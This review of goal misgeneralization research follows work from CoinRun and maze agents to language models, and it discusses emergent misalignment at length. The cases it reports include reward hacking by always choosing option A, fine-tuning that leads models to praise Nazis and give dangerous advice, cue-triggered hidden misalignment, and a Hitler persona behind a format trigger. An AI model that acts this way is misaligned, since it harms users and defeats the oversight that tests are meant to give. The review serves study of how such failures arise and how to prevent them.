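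These results are compatible with the consistency in CoinRun. Agents may learn the same feature from every random start when it has a clear advantage, while the choice depends on chance when two features are about equally easy to use. The backgrounds provide some evidence for this. The original textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, and agents tested on them treated the red line and the green line quite differently. Against plain black, the two tests gave much more similar results.

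### Mixtures of goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (2023), Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, rather than a single goal as we have assumed so far. They also found that the choice between goals was "often inexplicable".

Their proposed explanation starts from goal conditioning, a standard technique in which designers give an agent its goal as an extra input so that one network can pursue different goals. In *implicit* goal conditioning, subtle features of the environment select the goal, though no one intended them to. For example, an agent might go for one object when it starts near a wall and for another when it doesn't. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied behaved somewhat like this, since distances in the maze helped predict whether it went to the cheese or the corner.

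If this is right, the question of which goal the agent learned may have no single answer. We would need to know which goal the agent pursues in each kind of situation, and a designer who tested it in the wrong situations could miss a harmful goal. There is also a risk of overfitting, because with enough features to choose from, we can always find some that separate the episodes in which the agent did one thing from those in which it did another. Those features explain the agent's choice only if they also predict it in new episodes.

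### The actor and the critic

Two parts of one network can learn different proxies from the same experience. The CoinRun network has an "actor" output that chooses moves and a "critic" output that estimates future reward. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted. The critic assigned the highest value to the position next to the end wall, but the actor kept moving the agent through the wall whenever it could.

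Langosco and colleagues also traced the critic's estimate to individual pixels and found that the end wall influenced it at least as much as the coin did. They call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. This makes sense because the critic has to predict reward, and the wall is a good sign of how close the end is, while the actor only has to choose a direction, and right is nearly always correct. So even a critic with perfectly accurate values would not guarantee that the actor learns the right goal.

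The result also bears on whether the network contains a learned optimizer. The critic's estimate is the most obvious candidate for such an optimizer's objective. If the agent chose its moves by searching for positions that the critic rates highly, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. It did neither, so it was not running that search, though it may still run a search with some other objective.

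### Training on one goal after another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study of which goals agents learn. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in random 8 by 8 mazes. The object was a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, coloured black, red or blue. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step.

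The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps on a second object, which was always red or black. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108 agents.

In the tests, a maze contained two objects and the agent could reach either one first. The researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

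Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences among objects it had never met. To see whether it had them anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess federations rate players. The probability that the agent chooses *A* over *B* then depends only on the difference between their scores. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This average also covers agents from a later part of the study, almost 300 altogether.)

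Such coherent preferences are compatible with an objective inside the network, and a supporter of the learned-optimizer account might take them as a sign of one. But a network that simply moved strongly towards crosses and weakly towards red things would have equally consistent scores.

The preferences also depended on the agents' training history:

- Agents trained on a single object tended to generalize by shape more than by colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, the weakest.
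- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue things and diamonds, even though neither feature earned any reward in the second stage.
- If both goals had a feature in common, the second stage strengthened its value and the new feature gained less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
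- Reversing the order of the two goals often changed the final preferences if the goals had a feature in common, but had no strong effect otherwise.

Psychologists who study animal learning call the third pattern blocking. An animal that has learned that a bell means food learns little about a light that later comes on with the bell, because the bell already predicts the food.

### Latent policy gradients

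Brown and Young then predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one per colour or shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In a simplified version, each feature *i* has a fixed saliency *sᵢ*, which measures how readily the network picks it up, and a weight *wᵢ*, which changes in training. The value *V* of an object is the sum of *sᵢwᵢ* over its features. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

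*p* = exp(*V*) / (1 + exp(*V*))

and otherwise runs out of time. Training raises this probability, but a "temperature" *τ* stops it from going all the way to 1, because real agents are never perfect. For each feature of the goal, every small step of training changes the weight in proportion to

(1 − *τV*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *sᵢ*

The change is zero once *V* reaches 1/*τ*. Until then, all the weights of the goal's features grow in proportion to their saliencies, so we can jump straight to the end of training:

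new *wᵢ* = old *wᵢ* + *sᵢ* × (1/*τ* − *V*) / (sum of the squared saliencies of the goal's features)

In an illustrative case, the goal is a red cross, shape has a saliency of 2 and colour of 1, the weights start at zero and the temperature is 1. The squared saliencies add up to 5, so the weight for "cross" becomes 2/5 = 0.4 and the weight for "red" becomes 1/5 = 0.2. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives values of 0.8 for the shape and 0.2 for the colour. The shape has four times the value of the colour even though the two features predicted reward equally well, since every goal was both red and a cross. The ratio is four rather than two because saliency affects both how fast the weight grows and how much the weight affects behaviour.

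If this agent then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, it goes for the cross 50% of the time and the ring 27% of the time, and reaches neither about 22% of the time.

The same agent then trains on a red diamond. It already values red at 0.2, so *V* has to rise by only 0.8. The value of "diamond" rises from 0 to 0.64 and the value of "red" from 0.2 to 0.36. Without the earlier stage, "diamond" would have reached 0.8, so the existing value of red partly blocked it. "Cross" stays at 0.8 because the second stage had no crosses that could lower its value. The agent now values a red cross at 1.16 and a red diamond at 1, so it would still prefer its old goal to the new one, although all the feedback in both stages was correct.

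The model also covers training levels that contain a second, worthless object. Suppose a new agent trains on a red cross with a red diamond present. At the first step, "cross" gains twice as much value as "red" before we account for saliency, and "diamond" loses value. This is the expected result, because the extra object creates a distinguishing situation.

The real model is a little more complicated. It replaces the separate saliencies with a matrix, so that training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young estimated this matrix, the temperature and the starting weight from the agents' choices, 57 numbers in total for 298 agents. They then compared the model with simpler alternatives, using a measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed choices that would be zero for a perfect prediction:

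| Model | Predicting held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, predicting two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The results in the right-hand column are more impressive because the model wasn't fitted to any agents trained in two stages. The table also clearly rules out the idea that an agent just pursues its latest goal. The evidence that order matters is much weaker, since the version of the model that ignores order does almost as well. Order does affect preferences, but either its effects account for only a small part of the variation or the model doesn't yet describe them well.

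### Why shape won the second time

Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape, while Brown and Young's agents mostly preferred shape. Several differences between the studies could account for this.

The original maze pictures contained little information about shape, because after they were shrunk a line or a gem was at most four coloured pixels. Brown and Young drew each cell of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. But low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when both were clearly visible. Yellow also takes up two colour grids and red only one, so the original test was uneven in a way that has little to do with colour as people think of it. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each use a single grid.

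The particular shapes matter too. Brown and Young use the fitted matrix to calculate how strongly each feature drives generalization: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for both plus signs and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Diamonds are therefore weaker than red or blue. The agents' behaviour matches these figures. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds. The finding that shape beats colour is an average over the shapes and colours in this experiment, and different shapes might have reversed it.

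The networks also differed in design, and all these differences occurred together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most. It does show that "networks prefer colour" and "networks prefer shape" are both too general.

For the same reason, we shouldn't expect the particular preferences to carry over to other kinds of system. Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one type of maze. The shape bias they found agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, but a network that reads text doesn't process pictures patch by patch. They also trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for this. That seems fair for the averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's exceptions are a reason for caution about any individual agent. Brown and Young acknowledge that much longer training might also weaken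 the effects of saliency and early goals.

Some features may also attract language models more than their usefulness justifies. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model sometimes picked up useless keys and succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. Its attraction to keys probably comes from text rather than from how it processes pictures. Language models are also trained in several stages, so it would matter if goals learned early persisted in them too.

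### Does "inductive bias" explain anything?

"Inductive bias" can easily become a name for whatever happened. When the CoinRun agent went right, we could say that going right was the simpler goal. If it had gone for the coin, we could have said that a bright, distinctive object is more salient than a direction. Simplicity, salience and density can together account for almost any outcome, and the no-free-lunch theorems guarantee only that *some* bias was at work.

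A bias explains a result if someone can measure it in one set of cases and use it to predict others. By this standard, Langosco and colleagues' list of likely proxies is only a set of reasonable hypotheses, because they offered it together with the results it was supposed to explain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did better because their account made testable predictions, with one partial success and one clear failure.

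Brown and Young's model comes closest to an explanation. When fitted to one-stage agents, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents. When fitted to agents whose training levels had no worthless objects, it also predicted what agents would learn when the levels included them. When fitted to all the data, it closed about 79% of the gap between a model that assigns every outcome the same probability and the best possible model that gives each object a score.

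Even so, the model starts from measured saliencies and can't derive them. It assigns a strength to green only because the tests included green objects, and it can't predict the strength of an untested colour or shape. It also doesn't explain why a cross is more than twice as strong as a diamond. The model is still useful, just as a measured coefficient of friction is useful to an engineer who has no theory of surfaces. But it is of limited help to a developer worried about goal misgeneralization, because the relevant proxy may be a feature nobody thought to measure. A harder test would be to estimate saliencies in one game and predict, before any training, which goal agents will learn in another.

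## Language models: broad changes from narrow fine-tuning

Brown and Young's maze agents started from random parameters, and what they learned first affected what they learned next. A large language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, is far bigger. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, and it picks up languages, facts and the ways different kinds of people talk. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples or with rewards. By then, most of the inductive bias comes from pretraining. If several behaviours fit the fine-tuning data, we should expect the model to adopt one that pretraining has made easy to learn.

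### The answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models. They turned 1,266 short maths problems into questions with four options and always put the right answer at option A. They then trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with reinforcement learning, rewarding the right option and the right format. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. Control models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

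On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, which is about chance. Its control chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy after the same training. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1 8B isn't small for this experiment. One possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that the training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Training would then barely change a model that already solves nearly every problem.

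The models that collapsed could often still do the maths. They wrote out their reasoning before answering, and an automatic check found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the right number but picked a wrong option on 29% of questions. The 3-billion-parameter model did so on 19%, and their controls almost never did. When a second language model judged the answers, the figures were 43% and 66%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In one case, a model rejected option A in its reasoning and then chose it.

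Shah and colleagues use quick tuning as a test of capability. Here, another 200 training steps with shuffled options brought some models back to normal, but others recovered less well. Two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions.

Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and the feedback was certainly correct. But the "goal" is little more than a short rule, "choose A", which explains the behaviour completely, much as "say wolf if there is snow" explains the classifier. Given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model picked the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B, so malice doesn't explain its choices.

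### Insecure code

The best-known case of surprising generalization in language models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces behavior that looks a lot like malice. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, which the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on topics unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context. Betley and colleagues published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2026.

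The original study had two controls. Training on secure code caused no broad misalignment. The second control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. This also caused no broad misalignment in the original tests. The assistant's answers were identical to those in the main dataset, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a harmless request explains the insecure code without malicious intent, whereas malice is a natural explanation in the main dataset.

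Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than the insecure code did. When someone asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously absurd advice.

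Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so the model could not have copied a malicious tone from it, as it might from written examples. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

### Why the change is broad

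A model could fit the insecure-code data perfectly by writing insecure Python and changing nothing else. The data contain no ordinary conversations, so they rule out neither this narrow change nor a broader one that also affects how the model behaves in conversation. Underspecification explains why the broad change was possible, but why training so often produces it depends on inductive bias.

Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly in 2026. They found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* In general terms, a solution is efficient if a small change to the network is enough to fit the data, and stable if small disturbances don't spoil the fit. Dubiński and colleagues add that the two solutions have separate representations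 inside the model and that the model learns the general one by default during fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and stayed better aligned on other questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested on more questions. This is weak evidence that training cannot reach a narrow solution, because all the runs may have converged on the same solution.

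The most detailed explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activity down into 2.1 million separate features. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested these by adding them to the model's activity or subtracting them. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

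On this account, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more probable. The model then also shows the rest of those characters' behaviour. Something similar happened in the mazes, where an agent trained on a red cross also came to value other crosses. The toxic persona is a feature that pretraining made salient and that happened to fit the fine-tuning data.

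Pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' answers to each question and found an average correlation of about 0.30, so the pretrained models' harmlessness accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned models'. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted more of that variation, between 20% and 50%. The fine-tuning data must matter too, since different datasets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

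The length of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which evaluated more than a million answers, reports that broad misalignment appears late in training. It also reports that stopping early can produce a model that has learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. So the broad solution may be easier to sustain at a very low loss, but it isn't simply the one a model learns first.

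### Inoculation prompting

The control with the harmless requests suggests that developers could prevent unwanted learning by changing the training prompts while keeping the same answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without a special prompt, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often wrote in capitals after training, but in English. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model learned Spanish without the capitals.

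The answers stayed the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes one of the habits unsurprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. To test this, they first taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

The same idea has a simple mathematical form in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues. Suppose the feedback *O* pushes a trait *T* towards some level *T*\*(*O*), whatever the prompt. If the model starts at level *T*(*s*) when it sees training prompt *s*, training has to make up the difference:

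*T*\*(*O*) − *T*(*s*)

Suppose the feedback favours a level of 0.9 for the bad trait. A model that starts at 0.1 has to change by 0.8, but if the prompt already raises the level to 0.8, training adds only 0.1. If that change carries over between prompts, the model should end up not far above 0.1 when the prompt is removed. This predicts that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly will suppress it better after training, and the paper reports that they do. On its alignment blog, the AI company Anthropic cautions that the correlation is noisy and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Inoculation resembles the blocking in Brown and Young's maze agents.

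Tan and colleagues found that using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning on insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so training can reach a narrow solution. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

### Misalignment behind a cue

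Dubiński and colleagues show that a model can pass the usual tests after such a remedy and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. In another, they used fish recipes that included a poisonous ingredient, mixed with safe recipes for other dishes. They then asked the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

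| Fine-tuning | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Wording about teaching materials | Near zero | 7.1% |
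| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The fourth row limits what we can conclude from the original control, because the harmless requests did not fully prevent GPT-4.1 from learning to misbehave, even though the same training had almost no effect on GPT-4o (0.3% with the cue).

Like one more choice by Alice in the flight-booking example, the extra data narrowed down what the model could have learned. The ordinary conversations ruled out "misbehave everywhere" but not "misbehave when the prompt looks like code", which is what the model learned. Oddly, this narrow trigger produced broad misbehaviour. Given the cue, the model endorsed extreme views and gave harmful advice on subjects far from code.

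The kind of benign data also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, 75% insecure code was enough to cause mild misalignment in ordinary tests. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with conversations, GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment in such tests, even at 90% insecure code. The two groups graded answers differently, but a likely reason for the gap is that conversations look more like the test questions than secure code does. Training on benign data *after* the insecure code left much less misalignment than mixing the two, as the third row shows.

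Cues also matter in an experiment from Betley and colleagues' paper on "weird generalization". They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for answers in an unusual format. The answers to those 90 questions matched Hitler's biography, such as that his favourite composer was Wagner, but each could look harmless on its own. After training, the model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for the unusual format, in which case it often took on the character of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

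Dubiński and colleagues repeated this training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Given the format but no system prompt, most of these models almost never said that their name was Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. The rate was near 100% with the inoculation prompt and still substantial with "*Never* adopt any unexpected characters", so it can be hard to tell from a prompt's meaning whether it will trigger the behaviour.

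Two changes made inoculation safer. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time when trained on lies it had produced under that prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had produced the lies. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, but removing the reasoning and leaving only its empty markers still cut it to 6.3%.

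### Do these count as goal misgeneralization?

Broad changes from narrow fine-tuning are mostly not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which requires the feedback to be correct. A developer who wants a good coding assistant but trains it on code with hidden security holes has given it the wrong feedback. The feedback is also wrong in reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Dubiński and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to reward hack became misaligned elsewhere.

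It is better to say that these experiments begin with a fault in the data, and that underspecification and bias determine how far the fault spreads. The alternative is to assume that the researchers wanted a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise normal. Every training example was right by that standard, so the broad malice would be a wrong generalization from correct feedback. But any bad dataset is correct feedback for somebody who wanted the bad behaviour, so this reasoning would leave us unable to distinguish a wrong reward from a wrong generalization.

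Some datasets come closer to the strict definition because nothing in them is harmful. Tan and colleagues found some emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none in models fine-tuned on popular tastes. Zhang and colleagues trained on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow and still found broad misalignment, though less than with the most downvoted answers. If upvotes are a fair guide to good answers, the feedback there was roughly correct. But the misalignment may not reflect a new goal, because further training of any kind can erode a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment after training on ordinary human-written data only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or was a little misaligned to begin with.

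Goal misgeneralization also requires the model to pursue an unintended goal competently. GPT-4o's misaligned answers were often coherent, but it gave them 20% of the time in ordinary tests, so the hypothesis that it wants to do harm poorly predicts its next answer. Shah and colleagues require nearly optimal behaviour in their main examples, and choosing A 99% of the time meets that standard far better.

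### Reports from deployed models

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to be higher for answers that contained creature words.

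The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer. The result is evidence from the developer that a narrow reward changed a deployed model's behaviour more widely. The reward was faulty, though, since nobody meant to encourage mentions of goblins. Later models may also have learned the habit directly, because OpenAI found many references to goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples.

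Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe failures in which the training data may have been good. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can learn to associate the behaviour with an accidental feature of that set. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question triggered its habit of correcting people.

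The researchers built a program that searches for prompts that cause a given kind of failure. Of the 75 prompts it returned for each model and failure, 52% made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5 and 23% for GPT-5.1. These figures measure how easily the search succeeded and are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. Murray and colleagues traced failures to particular training data only in Tülu 3, whose developers have published the data. They attribute the failures to underspecification, because the data demonstrate that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify when. However, contradicting the user at the wrong moment is a misplaced habit, and only a loose definition of "goal" would include it.

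### Whether the explanations need a learned optimizer

None of these explanations mentions a search over options, and each could apply to a network that ranks nothing.

The toxic persona is an internal representation that influences behaviour, which is more than anyone has shown for the CoinRun agent. It might seem to be the explicit objective that the learned-optimizer account calls for. But it represents a kind of speaker. Wang and colleagues did not find a process that compares possible answers by how much harm they would do, and imitating a villain's way of talking doesn't require one. (They weren't looking for such a process either.)

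The size of the change is also relevant. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues, who set out to reproduce emergent misalignment as simply as they could, with adjustments as small as a rank-1 change to a single weight matrix. Such a small change is unlikely to create a search process that wasn't there before. It could redirect an existing one, but we would still need underspecification and pretraining to explain the new direction.

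Reasoning models are the best place to look for a search process, because they can compare options in writing. After training on wrong answers, o3-mini's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT". A model that adopts such a character and then plans in its reasoning could be a learned optimizer with a bad objective. But GPT-4o became misaligned without writing any reasoning first, and in the experiment with option A, models reasoned to the right answer and then chose the wrong one.
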